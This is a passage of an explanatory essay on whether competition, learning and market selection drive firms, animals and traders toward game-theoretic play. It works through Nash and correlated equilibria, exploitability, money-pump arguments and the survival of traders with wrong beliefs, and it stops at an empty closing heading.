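# Is game theory destiny? Whether learning and selection make agents play strategically

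## What is the claim that game theory is destiny?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern first set it out in general form in a 1944 book. Economists now use it to study auctions and price competition, political scientists to study deterrence, and biologists to study contests between animals.

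Much of game theory works out what ideally rational players would do. Firms, animals and people fall well short of that ideal, so we need a further argument to connect the theory with their behaviour. The claim that game theory is destiny is one such argument. On this view, agents who don't play as game theory prescribes lose resources to those who do. The losers learn to play better, go broke or die out, so any population under competition moves towards game-theoretic play, whether or not anyone intends it.

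### The basic concepts

A game, in the technical sense, is any situation in which each player's payoff depends on the other players' choices as well as its own. The payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the player. It may stand for a firm's money, an animal's expected offspring or a person's satisfied preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of a fugitive who must cross a river by one of three bridges while an armed pursuer waits, unseen, at one of them. The first bridge is otherwise safe. Falling rocks kill one crosser in ten at the second, and cobras kill one in five at the third. Without the pursuer, the fugitive would take the safe bridge, but a pursuer would expect him to do that.

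A best response is a choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others choose or what the player believes they will choose. If the fugitive is sure the pursuer is at the safe bridge, his best response is to risk the rocks.

Sometimes a player can choose well without any such belief. In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately and offer each the same terms:

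| | Partner confesses | Partner stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| You confess | 5 years each | You go free, partner gets 10 years |
| You stay silent | You get 10 years, partner goes free | 2 years each |

Confessing gives you the shorter sentence in both columns. Silence is therefore a strictly dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy does better whatever the other players do. Both suspects confess and serve five years each, although they would have served only two if both had stayed silent.

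Joint confession is also a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium need not be good for any player, and a game can have more than one. Suppose two players each choose A or B, and receive 10 apiece if both choose A, 1 apiece if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Both choosing A is an equilibrium, but so is both choosing B, because a player who switches alone from B to A gets 0 instead of 1.

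At the river no pair of definite choices is an equilibrium, because one side would always do better at another bridge. The solution is a pair of mixed strategies, which choose actions at random with fixed probabilities. With the encyclopedia's figures, the pursuer should wait at the safe bridge about 40 per cent of the time, at the rocks 34 per cent and at the cobras 26 per cent. The fugitive then survives about 60 per cent of the time whichever bridge he takes. In equilibrium he takes the safe bridge 30 per cent of the time, the rocks 33 per cent and the cobras 37 per cent. He uses the deadliest bridge most because the pursuer watches it least. Few people would find those numbers by intuition. The game is in effect zero-sum: what one side wins, the other loses.

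Correlated equilibrium loosens the idea by letting players condition their choices on a common signal. It is a pattern of joint play in which no player gains by departing from its part. Suppose two drivers meet at a crossing, where going while the other waits is worth 1, waiting is worth 0, and crashing is worth −10. Without a signal, if both must use the same strategy, the only equilibrium is for each to go at random one time in eleven, which gives an average payoff of zero and an occasional crash. If a traffic light shows one driver green and the other red, each does best to obey it, because waiting is better than crashing when the other goes, and going is better than waiting when the other waits. They never crash, and each averages half a point if the light is green for each driver half the time.

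All these definitions describe where play might settle, while level-k reasoning describes how far a player thinks ahead. In the standard example, everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. A level-0 player picks without thought, so a crowd of them averages about 50. A level-1 player best-responds to that crowd by guessing 33, and a level-2 player best-responds to level 1 by guessing 22. Level k guesses 50 × (2/3)^k, which shrinks towards 0 as k grows. The only equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0, since at any higher common guess each player would want to go lower. But 0 is a poor guess in a room full of level-1 players, and in experiments most people start between levels 0 and 3.

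### Five steps that can fail separately

The argument from competition to game-theoretic play needs each of the following to hold.

1. Bad play costs something. It may not. Against a pursuer who mixes in the proportions above, a fugitive who always takes the safe bridge survives exactly as often as one who randomises perfectly. The habit becomes expensive only when pursuers start to exploit it.
2. Learning or selection acts on the cost. Players have to notice the loss and change, or else shrink in number or wealth. A small loss can disappear among the ordinary swings of luck.
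3. The process settles. *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash*, an essay on evolutionary game theory, gives the counterexample of side-blotched lizards, whose males come in three types. Orange males dominate blue ones, blue males outcompete yellow ones, and yellow males sneak past orange ones to mate. Each type thrives when its victims are common, and the proportions keep cycling.
4. It settles on an equilibrium. A population can stop changing for other reasons, for instance because everyone copies everyone else and nobody has ever tried the better strategy.
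5. The players come to understand the game, and do not merely play as if they did.

An economist who only wants to predict prices doesn't need to assume that agents understand what they are doing, but anyone who expects competition to produce shrewd agents who can handle an unfamiliar game does.

### Where the argument comes from

The selection part of the claim grew out of a dispute over firms. The textbook assumption was that firms maximise profit, and critics replied that managers have neither the information nor the habits of mind to do so. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, agreed with the critics and went further, arguing that managers could not follow the instruction "maximise profit" under uncertainty, because each action has a range of possible outcomes and the ranges overlap. Alchian proposed looking instead at how the market selects firms. Those that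 make profits survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever their reasons for acting as they did.

Alchian imagines thousands of travellers setting out from Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where people will still be travelling, even though no traveller considered petrol when choosing. The same reasoning applies to wages. Suppose wages rise and every employer, when asked, denies having adjusted the workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour per unit of capital now have lower costs than the others and survive more often, so the average firm comes to use less labour per unit of capital, as theory predicts, even if no single firm changes.

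This result is weaker than it may look, as Alchian recognized. Firms survive by being better than their actual rivals, and the survivors can still be far from the best possible: "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf." Long survival doesn't prove merit either. Alchian borrowed a calculation from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the first winner has lost the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A century-old firm may owe its age to skill, but we can't tell without knowing how many firms started out.

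Alchian also doubted that learning would lead to an optimum. Trial and error gets there only if players can tell a success from a failure, and only if no step along the way makes them worse off. A near-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, for example, can climb to the top of one rock and still be far below the top of the mound. When the environment keeps changing, a firm cannot compare its latest attempt with the one before.

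In 1953 Milton Friedman went further, arguing that firms behave as if they maximised their expected returns, because those that stray too far from doing so lose resources and cannot last unless somebody keeps paying for them. He compared them to an expert billiard player, who makes shots as if he knew the mathematics of colliding balls and would not be an expert if he did not get roughly the results that the mathematics gives. On this view, it does not matter how managers say they make decisions. Blume and Easley (2007) discuss this passage alongside Alchian's in *Market Competition and Selection* and point out that selection works only on behaviour that is already present. If no firm maximises profit, the market has no maximiser to select. The economist Stephen Enke had partly answered this in 1951 by arguing that active competition would in the long run leave only firms at or very near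 the optimum, but that too requires somebody to have found the optimum, by skill or by luck.

Economists have since used Alchian's paper for opposite purposes. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a history of its origins, evolutionary economists honour it as a revival of their approach, while mainstream economists value it as a defence of maximisation. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, combine the two views, arguing that firms cannot really maximise but that markets adopt the fittest, so economists may model firms as if they maximised. Alchian supports that reading only grudgingly. In a footnote, he allows that a reader may take the paper as a reason why the textbook model predicts well, but immediately adds that the dangers of doing so are already plain.

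Neither Alchian nor Friedman was writing about games in the strict sense. In the Chicago example, the petrol stays where it is no matter how many travellers take the road. In a game, each player's environment consists of other players who are also adjusting, so a strategy that works today may stop working because it has become popular.

John Nash had already dealt with that case in his 1950 Princeton doctoral thesis, which introduced his equilibrium and offered two interpretations of it. Under the first, which became the standard account, an equilibrium is a rational prediction of how rational players would behave. Nash called the second the "mass-action" interpretation. In the Nobel seminar published as *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), the mathematician Harold Kuhn remarked that neither interpretation appears in any of Nash's other publications,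 and the economist Jörgen Weibull said that mass action had been largely unknown until recently.

Nash imagined a large population for each role in the game, such as one of smugglers and one of border guards at the three bridges. One member of each is drawn at random to play, over and over. The participants need not know the structure of the game or be capable of complicated reasoning; they only gather experience of how well each strategy does. Nash argued that once they have enough experience, they use only the strategies that do best against what the other population is doing. Every strategy in use is then a best response to the other population's average behaviour, which is the condition for a Nash equilibrium. Individual smugglers don't have to randomise, as long as 30 per cent of them use the safe bridge, 33 per cent the rocks and 37 per cent the cobras.

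Weibull saw a similarity between Nash's argument and Friedman's later defence of maximisation, though Friedman's firms faced market competition without strategic interaction. Nash's reasoning is sound given his assumption that each population uses each strategy with "a stable average frequency". He showed that a population is at an equilibrium once it has settled and learned which strategies do best, but not that it will settle. If guards crowd the safe bridge, smugglers leave it and the guards follow them, and nothing in the argument guarantees that the chase dies down. Weibull added that the result also depends on how players learn, because a population whose players only imitate strategies already in use can be at rest without being at an equilibrium.

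### As-if play and understanding

Even if the process settles where Nash said it would, the smugglers need not understand why their trade divides among the bridges as it does. Their behaviour is as-if play, meaning that it matches a game-theoretic solution whether or not the player understands why. The purest cases come from biology. The economist Reinhard Selten, speaking at the same seminar, described the strategies of animals and plants as inherited programs of behaviour that involve no conscious deliberation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes strategic reasoning from merely strategic behaviour, and notes that theorists who want game theory to explain the reasoning face problems that those concerned only with the behaviour can avoid.

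The difference shows when the game changes. In Alchian's story, someone moves the petrol to another road. Traffic shifts to that road even though no driver changes roads, because the cars on the old road run out of petrol and the cars stranded on the new one can now move. A driver who knew that the old road had worked because it had petrol would have changed roads. That driver has some strategic sophistication, which in a game means the ability to predict what others will do from their beliefs and preferences, and to respond well.

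Sophisticated players do not always choose the equilibrium, however. A group that plays the guessing game many times can approach 0 only because each member guesses a little below the last winning number. If one of these experienced players then joins a group of newcomers and guesses 0, they will probably lose. A player who understands the game will consider what newcomers are likely to guess, and may well answer 22.

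## What does a player lose by ignoring game theory?

The argument from competition needs bad play to cost something. In a two-player zero-sum game we can say exactly how much. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that every such game with finitely many actions has a value, v, which is the average payoff that one player can secure and to which a careful opponent can hold that player. Write u(x, y) for the first player's expected payoff when the two use mixed strategies x and y. Then

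max over x [min over y u(x, y)] = min over y [max over x u(x, y)] = v

On the left, the first player picks the strategy with the best worst case. On the right, the opponent picks the strategy that leaves the first player the least to gain. Because the two numbers are equal, a player with a minimax strategy doesn't have to predict the opponent. *Approximate exploitability* (2020), a paper on finding best responses in large games, states that the strategy earns at least v on average against every opponent. In these games the minimax strategies are also the Nash equilibrium strategies.

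Any other strategy may fall short of v against an opponent who knows it. The shortfall is its exploitability, which *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) defines as the amount a best-responding adversary wins beyond its own game value:

exploitability of x = v − min over y u(x, y)

### A loss needs an exploiter

In rock-paper-scissors at a stake of 1 a round, the value is 0 and the minimax strategy is to show each sign a third of the time. Suppose a player shows rock half the time and the other two signs a quarter each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds, draws a quarter and loses a quarter, so the rock-heavy player loses an average of 0.25 a round. Always playing rock would break even against her and always playing scissors would lose, so her exploitability is 0.25. If she starts with 100, her money lasts 400 rounds on average. She may take a while to notice,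 because after ten rounds she will be level or ahead more than one time in five.

Against an opponent who plays the equal mix, the same player loses nothing on average. The same is true of the fugitive who always takes the safe bridge against a pursuer who mixes correctly. Anyone who tries to exploit her habit also takes a risk. Always playing paper has an exploitability of 1, since an opponent who notices can win every round with scissors. *StratFormer* (2026), on poker programs that adapt to their opponents, notes that a best response earns the most against a fixed opponent but can be highly exploitable if the player has misjudged that opponent.

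The equilibrium player is safe but gives up the 0.25 a round that paper would win from a rock-heavy player. Among rock-heavy players, someone who plays paper therefore wins more than the equilibrium player does. One compromise is to play paper one round in five and the equal mix otherwise, which wins 0.05 a round from the rock-heavy player and can lose at most 0.2 a round to anybody else. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, discuss methods for profiting from an opponent's errors while still guaranteeing the value of the game, and report that such methods have worked in small games with hidden information. These methods can't work in a single round of rock-paper-scissors, because only the equal mix guarantees the game's value of 0.

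Some errors do cost money against every opponent. If the rules also let a player forfeit the round and pay 1, forfeiting loses money even to an equilibrium player who isn't looking for weaknesses. Competition should easily expose that sort of mistake, whereas the rock habit can survive as long as nobody plays paper.

### Earning more, and earning more than others

In a zero-sum game, earning a lot and beating your opponent are the same thing. In other games they come apart, as in this prisoner's dilemma with payoffs in money:

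| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 each | You get 0, other gets 5 |
| You defect | You get 5, other gets 0 | 1 each |

A defector beats a cooperator 5 to 0 and never scores less than its partner. But two defectors score only 1 each, while two cooperators score 3 each. A defector can therefore win or draw every encounter and still finish with a lower total than cooperators who meet one another. Whether defection helps a player depends on whom it is competing with.

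The same distinction weakens Friedman's claim that firms must behave as if they maximised profit or go under. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that the claim can fail when firms have market power. Such a firm can give up some profit in a way that hurts its rivals even more. It is then less likely to survive than if it had maximised profit, but more likely to survive than its rivals.

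A firm can reduce its own profit and still get ahead of its rival. Suppose two firms make the same good at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If each makes 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16, and neither can earn more by changing its output alone. If one firm expands to 6 units, the price falls to 2, and that firm earns 12 while its rival earns 8. The expanding firm earns 4 less than before but 4 more than its rival. If the rival also expands to 6, the price drops to zero and both earn nothing, but neither can get ahead of the other by changing its output alone.

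In two-player games, according to *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* (2010), a strategy is stable in Schaffer's sense when it is an equilibrium of a new game in which each player's payoff is its original payoff minus the other's. The firms that drove their price to zero were playing this new game well. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, point out that the subtraction turns any two-player game into a zero-sum one.

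Spite of this kind works best in small groups. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, found that the stable degree of spite rises as the population shrinks. Suppose you can pay 1 to destroy 5 of one rival's wealth. With two rivals, their average loss is 2.5, so you gain 1.5 on the average rival. With five rivals you only break even, and with a hundred you spend 1 to lower their average by 0.05. Friedman's argument is therefore most reliable in markets where no single firm can do the others much harm.

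Equilibrium players can fall behind even when nobody is spiteful and only absolute earnings count. Hargreaves Heap and Seven compare them with players who always use maximin, which means choosing the option with the best worst case. Maximin suits zero-sum games, but it can also hold up in other games, such as the one below. The table gives your payoff, and the other player faces the same table.

| Your choice | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
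|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 7 | 2 |

The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal probabilities, which earns them an average of 3 each. A maximin player always chooses A, which never earns less than 2.5. Two maximin players earn 4 each when they meet, while a maximin player and an equilibrium player average 3 each. If players meet at random, the maximin players therefore earn more on average.

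Maximin players do have a weakness, since anyone who expects them to play A can answer with B and get 5, leaving them with 2.5. Equilibrium players don't exploit this because they play the same fixed mix against every opponent. But Hargreaves Heap and Seven also give a game in which maximin holds its own against players who best-respond to it. They also prove that when mutual maximin beats every Nash equilibrium for both players, small changes to the payoffs generally preserve that ranking. So in some games, a player can ignore equilibrium and lose nothing. The theorems don't show which games real competitors face.

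### Money pumps

The losses so far have been averages, or have depended on which opponents a player meets. Another argument says that irrational players can be made to lose for certain. The version for one person goes back to the statistician Bruno de Finetti, and *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium* (Nau and McCardle, 1991) sets out his 1937 account in terms of small bets. Suppose you will pay 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if it rains tomorrow, and 0.50 for a ticket worth 1 if it stays dry. Someone who sells you both collects 1.10 and pays out 1 whatever the weather, which makes you a "money pump". De Finetti showed that you are safe from such schemes exactly when your prices obey the laws of probability.

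Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, extended the argument to several players at once. Their bettor stands outside the game and knows the payoffs but has no idea what anyone will do. One of their examples is this game, with Row's payoff first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Bottom | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |

If Row plays Bottom, Row must think Bottom at least as good as Top. Row should then accept a small side bet that pays the difference, Bottom's payoff minus Top's. That difference is −1 whatever Column does, so Row loses the bet for certain. Column's bet, if Column plays Right, pays Right's payoff minus Left's, which is −1 against Top and +1 against Bottom. The bettor takes Row's bet at double stakes and Column's at single stakes, with each bet in force only if the player makes the move in question:

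| Outcome | Bettor wins from Row | Bettor wins from Column | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top, Left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top, Right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom, Left | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Bottom, Right | 2 | −1 | 1 |

The bettor never loses, and wins unless the players choose Top and Left. Column's mistake in playing Right is subtler than Row's in playing Bottom. Right is a good reply to Bottom, but Bottom is strictly dominated, so Column is counting on Row to blunder. If Row does blunder, the bettor wins more from Row than Column wins from the bettor.

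Nau and McCardle call an outcome jointly coherent if no such scheme can make money from it. Their theorem is that an outcome is jointly coherent exactly when it has positive probability in some correlated equilibrium, the kind of equilibrium in which players may follow a shared signal. The proof rests on a standard fact about linear inequalities. Either there are stakes at which the bettor never loses and wins if this outcome occurs, or there is a probability distribution π over outcomes that gives this one positive probability and makes every side bet worth accepting on average. The second condition means that, for each player, each action and each alternative to it,

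Σ π(s) × [payoff from the action − payoff from the alternative] ≥ 0

where the sum runs over the outcomes s in which the player takes that action, and the others' choices stay as they are in s. These inequalities are the definition of a correlated equilibrium. At least one outcome is always safe. Otherwise some player would have chosen wrongly no matter what they all did, and, as the paper puts it, "life would be terribly unfair".

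The theorem doesn't lead specifically to Nash equilibrium. In another of the paper's examples, the only Nash equilibrium gives each player a payoff of 7, while a correlated equilibrium gives each an average of 7.5. No outcome of that game gives the bettor a sure profit.

### How much the bettor proves

A player can lose nothing to the bettor and still do badly. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, if the bettor takes side bets at a tenth of the payoffs, two cooperators each lose 0.2, because defecting would have earned them 2 more, and end up with 2.8. Two defectors lose nothing to the bettor but end up with 1 each. Nau (2011), in *Imprecise Probabilities in Non-cooperative Games*, explains that this happens because the bets include only what a player would gain by changing its own move, and the benefit it gets from other players' moves cancels out.

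The bettor also judges single outcomes, so a bad habit can go unpunished. Every pair of signs in rock-paper-scissors can occur in equilibrium, so the bettor has no sure profit against the player who favors rock. To exploit that habit, someone has to play paper and risk losing. Failures to coordinate can also go unpunished. In Nau's example, two players each get something if their choices match and nothing if they don't. Both mismatched outcomes are jointly coherent, because each has positive probability in a mixed equilibrium.

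The argument also assumes that players will accept the bets, but a firm has good reason to hide its payoffs from competitors. Nau concedes that secrecy or deception might keep players from betting honestly, but replies that modelling this would need a larger game, whose rules the players would also have to know. That is a fair reason for a theory to start with the bets, but it doesn't make a secretive firm more likely to offer them.

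The basic theorem also assumes that players value each extra unit of money equally. Risk-averse players offer the bettor less generous terms, so the bettor can exploit fewer patterns of play. In matching pennies, where two players each show heads or tails and one of them wins if the coins match, the only correlated equilibrium makes all four outcomes equally likely. With a particular degree of risk aversion, Nau finds that distributions in which one outcome has a probability of 8/15 are also consistent with the bets.

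Finally, a player loses money only if someone is there to take it. Nau and McCardle accept that the betting market usually doesn't exist. They reply that players who can't even imagine such a market could hardly know one another's payoffs exactly, as game theorists routinely assume they do. This is a good reply to a game theorist who makes that assumption, but selection needs real losses, which an imaginary bettor can't cause. Nau and McCardle do expect the presence of predatory traders to favour agents who appear rational, most visibly in markets with many such traders.

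## Do markets take wealth from people with wrong beliefs?

The bettor in the money-pump argument is imaginary, but traders in financial markets make real bets. Someone who buys a share at 50 because she expects it to reach 60 loses money if it falls to 40, and the seller is better off for having sold it. The market selection hypothesis is the claim that such trades move wealth to people with accurate beliefs until the others no longer matter. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, quote an early version by the economist Paul Cootner. He argued in 1964 that traders who consistently forecast better than average would grow richer, so their forecasts would influence the price more and bring it closer to the true value.

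### How wealth follows accurate beliefs

The standard model uses tickets that pay 1 if a particular event happens and nothing otherwise. Economists call them Arrow securities. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.6 in every period, and two traders start with 100 each. The accurate trader believes the probability is 0.6, and the mistaken trader believes it is 0.5. Both save at the same rate, which for simplicity means that they reinvest everything. Each divides her money between "yes" and "no" tickets in proportion to her beliefs, so the accurate trader spends 60 on yes and 40 on no, while the mistaken trader spends 50 on each. With 200 tickets of each kind for sale, a yes ticket costs 110/200 = 0.55 and a no ticket costs 0.45. They finish the period with these amounts:

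| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate trader | 109.1 | 88.9 |
| Mistaken trader | 90.9 | 111.1 |

The mistaken trader's wealth relative to the accurate trader's is multiplied by 0.5/0.6 if the event happens and by 0.5/0.4 if it doesn't. Using natural logarithms, the average change in the logarithm of that ratio is

0.6 × log(0.5/0.6) + 0.4 × log(0.5/0.4) ≈ −0.020

The 0.020 is the relative entropy of the mistaken belief, which measures how far it is from the truth:

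relative entropy = Σ true probability × log(true probability / believed probability)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. It is zero only for a correct belief. The mistaken trader's relative wealth therefore shrinks by about 2 per cent a period and halves about every 34 periods. Luck can hide this for a long time. After 100 periods, the mistaken trader still has nearly a one in five chance of being the richer of the two.

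The price of 0.55 is the average of the two beliefs, weighted by wealth. When the accurate trader is twice as rich as the other, the price is about 0.567, and in the long run it approaches 0.6. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) uses the same kind of average for election betting, with each trader's belief weighted by the money she commits. According to Blume and Easley, if nobody's belief is correct, the price in this model approaches whichever belief is closest to the truth.

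In rock-paper-scissors, a habit of playing rock does a player no harm until somebody plays paper. In a market, a trader can gain from another's mistake without looking for it. The price lies between their two beliefs, so the accurate trader takes the right side of the bet just by acting on her own opinion.

Her way of dividing her money is the Kelly rule, which J. L. Kelly set out in 1956 for repeated gambling. It maximises the average growth rate of wealth rather than expected wealth. At a fixed price of 0.55, someone who bets everything on yes has an expected gain of 9 per cent a period, against about 1 per cent for someone who follows the Kelly rule. But the person who bets everything loses it all the first time the event fails to happen, and has about a 0.6 per cent chance of lasting ten periods.

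### Who survives

Blume and Easley proved in 1992 that if one trader's rule for saving and investing gives the highest expected growth in her share of wealth, she eventually owns everything. A trader who follows the Kelly rule and has the highest savings rate in the market achieves this growth. Traders in that model save according to fixed rules. Sandroni (2000) and Blume and Easley's *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006) instead let traders choose how much to consume and save.

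Their main results need two conditions. Markets must be complete, meaning that traders can bet on every possible event, and the economy's total resources must neither grow without limit nor shrink to nothing. Survival then depends only on the accuracy of a trader's beliefs and on her discount factor, which is the weight she gives to consumption next period relative to consumption now. Her attitude to risk doesn't matter. When the event has the same probability every period and traders' beliefs are fixed, Blume and Easley combine the two in a survival index:

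survival index = log(discount factor) − relative entropy of her beliefs

A trader vanishes, meaning her consumption falls towards zero, if her index is below the highest in the market. If all traders are equally patient and some have correct beliefs, only those with correct beliefs survive, and prices become correct.

The reason is that traders with different beliefs expect different futures. The mistaken trader is certain that, in the long run, the event will happen half the time. She thinks a future where it happens 60 per cent of the time is impossible, so she sells the accurate trader her claims to consumption in any such future. The event does happen 60 per cent of the time, so she ends up with nothing to consume.

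A trader with wrong beliefs can still win if she is patient enough. Suppose the accurate trader has a discount factor of 0.95. The mistaken trader has the higher index if her discount factor is above 0.95 × e^0.0201, or about 0.969. She then ends up with all the wealth, and the price converges to the wrong value, 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.97, she would win very slowly, with the accurate trader's wealth relative to hers halving about every thousand periods.

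Two different beliefs can also be equally wrong. When the truth is 0.6, a trader who believes 0.5 and another who believes about 0.695 have the same relative entropy. If they are equally patient and have no better-informed rival, both survive, and wealth swings between them forever. *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs* (Massari 2017) shows that a trader who always copies whichever of them is ahead is ruined, even if trading is free. The copier switches only after the new leader has overtaken the old one, so it holds the old leader's losing position at every change of leader, and these losses add up.

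Traders may also learn as they go. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, compare two ways of learning. A Bayesian starts with a list of possible probabilities and shifts weight towards those that fit the evidence. A no-regret learner needs no such list. It tries to keep its regret low, where regret is how much less it earned than the best fixed investment rule would have earned in hindsight. When regret is measured in logarithms of wealth, the difference between two traders' regrets exactly determines how their relative wealth has changed. A trader therefore survives only if its regret stays no more than a fixed amount above any rival's.

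This is a demanding standard. Suppose a learner's regret after T periods is log T. Its average regret per period falls towards zero, which researchers on learning algorithms usually count as success. But a Bayesian's expected regret stays below a fixed limit if the truth is on its short list. Against a rival whose regret stays constant, the learner's wealth relative to the rival's falls towards zero in proportion to 1/T.

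The Bayesian can easily lose this advantage, though. If the true probability is 0.6 and the list contains only 0.5 and 0.65, the Bayesian settles on 0.65 and loses about 0.005 a period for ever, so any no-regret learner will eventually drive it out of the market. Easley and colleagues find that even tiny random errors in updating can have the same effect.

### When accurate traders lose

The theorems fail if traders can't bet on everything. Blume and Easley construct a market with a single asset, which doubles an investor's money each period. One buyer knows this, while an optimist expects the asset to triple her money. The optimist saves more as a result, and the accurate buyer has no way to bet against her. The accurate buyer starts with half of their combined wealth and has less than 3 per cent by the tenth period. The example is contrived, but it shows how an error can make someone richer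 by leading her to save more. In a similar example, adding the missing bets makes the optimist vanish.

Rational investors can also lose because their goals don't favour survival. The trader who puts everything on yes has correct beliefs and acts rationally if she cares only about expected wealth, but she still goes broke. In their 1992 model, Blume and Easley found that even when everyone saves at the same rate, investors with rational portfolio rules can lose out to investors whose rules no rational person would choose. The later theorems avoid this case partly by assuming that traders will do almost anything to avoid being left with nothing.

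The difference between earning high expected returns and surviving is also central to a dispute over noise traders, people who trade on worthless information as if it were news. J. Bradford De Long and three co-authors argued in 1990 that noise traders can earn higher expected returns than rational traders because they take more risk. In 1991 they added that noise traders may survive as a group even if almost all of them do badly, because a lucky few get rich enough to make up for the rest.

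Blume and Easley reply that this argument works only with an infinite number of traders. Suppose a million people each put everything on yes every period, each betting on a separate event at a fixed price of 0.55. After 27 periods about one will be left, with roughly ten million times her original stake. The group is then about ten times richer than when it started, but all its wealth depends on her next bet. Any finite group of such gamblers eventually loses everything.

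Massari (2019), in *Market selection in large economies*, finds that lucky traders can beat skilled ones when there are infinitely many kinds of trader. In his model, an urn starts with one red ball and one white ball. Each period someone draws a ball and returns it with another of the same colour. The share of red balls eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Skilled traders can see into the urn, so they always know the correct odds. Each unskilled trader sticks to one guess about the share of red, and together their guesses cover every possibility, so someone's guess matches the final share. If traders are not too averse to risk, the unskilled group saves more than the skilled group and ends up with all the wealth, most of which goes to whoever guessed right.

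In Massari's model, prices become accurate even though the skilled traders lose all their wealth, so accurate prices are poor evidence that the surviving traders are skilled. Massari also cites work by Leonid Kogan and others in which mistaken traders lose their wealth but go on distorting prices for ever.

### Firms that maximise profit

Alchian and Friedman made their argument about firms, whose survival depends on the cash they hold as well as on what they earn. According to Blume and Easley, Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner showed in 1999 that a firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends will eventually go bankrupt. Its owners want dividends, so they limit the firm's cash reserves, and sooner or later a run of losses uses them up.

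Suppose a firm starts with 5, gains 1 each year with probability 0.6 or loses 1 with probability 0.4, and closes if it runs out of money. If its owners take out everything above 5, it is certain to fail, after about 74 years on average. If they take nothing out, it has an 87 per cent chance of surviving for ever. Owners get nothing from a firm that never pays them, but a firm can pay some dividends and still keep enough to have a chance of surviving for ever. Dutta and Radner concluded that if new firms are sufficiently varied, almost every firm still in business in the distant future will not have maximised profit.

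Price changes also complicate selection. Sidney Winter and Richard Nelson built models in which profit-maximising firms reinvest their earnings, grow fastest and come to dominate, but they held prices fixed. *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) lets prices change as firms grow, so growth by one type of firm can change which type is most profitable. If the process settles, only profit maximisers remain, but it may never settle, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones along the way.

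### How long it takes

If each period in the ticket example is a year, the mistaken trader takes about 34 years, most of a career, to lose half her relative wealth. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, found that selection was excessively slow in a model of financial markets. Yan also found that the outcome depends on investors' attitudes to risk as well as their patience and accuracy, and that slight differences in preferences can let an investor with wrong beliefs dominate.

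Markets take wealth from mistaken traders faster when those traders make more bets. With ten independent bets a year like the one in the example, the mistaken trader's relative wealth would halve in about three and a half years. Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden (2013), in *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy*, studied investors who make mistakes about many assets at once. In their calibration, an investor whose estimates of expected returns are off by 20 per cent loses almost 95 per cent of her wealth in about 25 years. Selection may be reasonably fast among people who trade many assets on their own judgement, but it will have little effect on someone who makes one big investment in a lifetime.

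In some models, mistaken traders never disappear. Zhang (2026), in *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets*, assumes that disciplined traders profit from the errors of traders who follow their emotions or the crowd, who in turn benefit from the better prices that disciplined trading provides. Each type then does better when it is rare. In Zhang's numerical example, the market settles with 37.5 per cent disciplined traders. The result follows almost directly from the assumed mutual benefit, and Zhang doesn't test the model on market data.

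### Traders who choose at random

A market can also work well without removing anybody. In 1993, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder published experiments with "zero-intelligence" traders, computer programs that make bids and offers at random. The programs traded in a double auction, in which both buyers and sellers propose prices. Under a budget constraint, no buyer could pay more than the good was worth to it and no seller could accept less than its cost. These markets still achieved most of the possible gains from trade. Gode and Sunder concluded that a market's rules can partly substitute for its traders' rationality.

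One objection is that much of this result comes from the budget constraint, which stops traders from trading at a loss. Suppose two buyers value a good at 10 and 6, and two sellers can make it for 4 and 8. The total gain is highest, at 6, when only the first buyer and the lower-cost seller trade. Random trading may instead pair the first buyer with the higher-cost seller and the second buyer with the lower-cost one, for a total gain of 4. Some of the possible gain is lost, but the constraint ensures that every trade produces some. Without it, the second buyer could pay 8 for something worth 6 to her. Refusing to trade at a loss is a small piece of rational behaviour, whether it comes from the trader or from the rules of the market.

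Efficiency also doesn't determine who gets the gains. If the first buyer trades with the cheaper seller, the total gain is 6 whether the price is 5 or 9. A seller who guessed that the buyer would go as high as 10 could hold out for nearly all of the gain. So a market of random traders can be efficient even though each of them would do badly against a shrewd trader.

### Accurate beliefs without strategy

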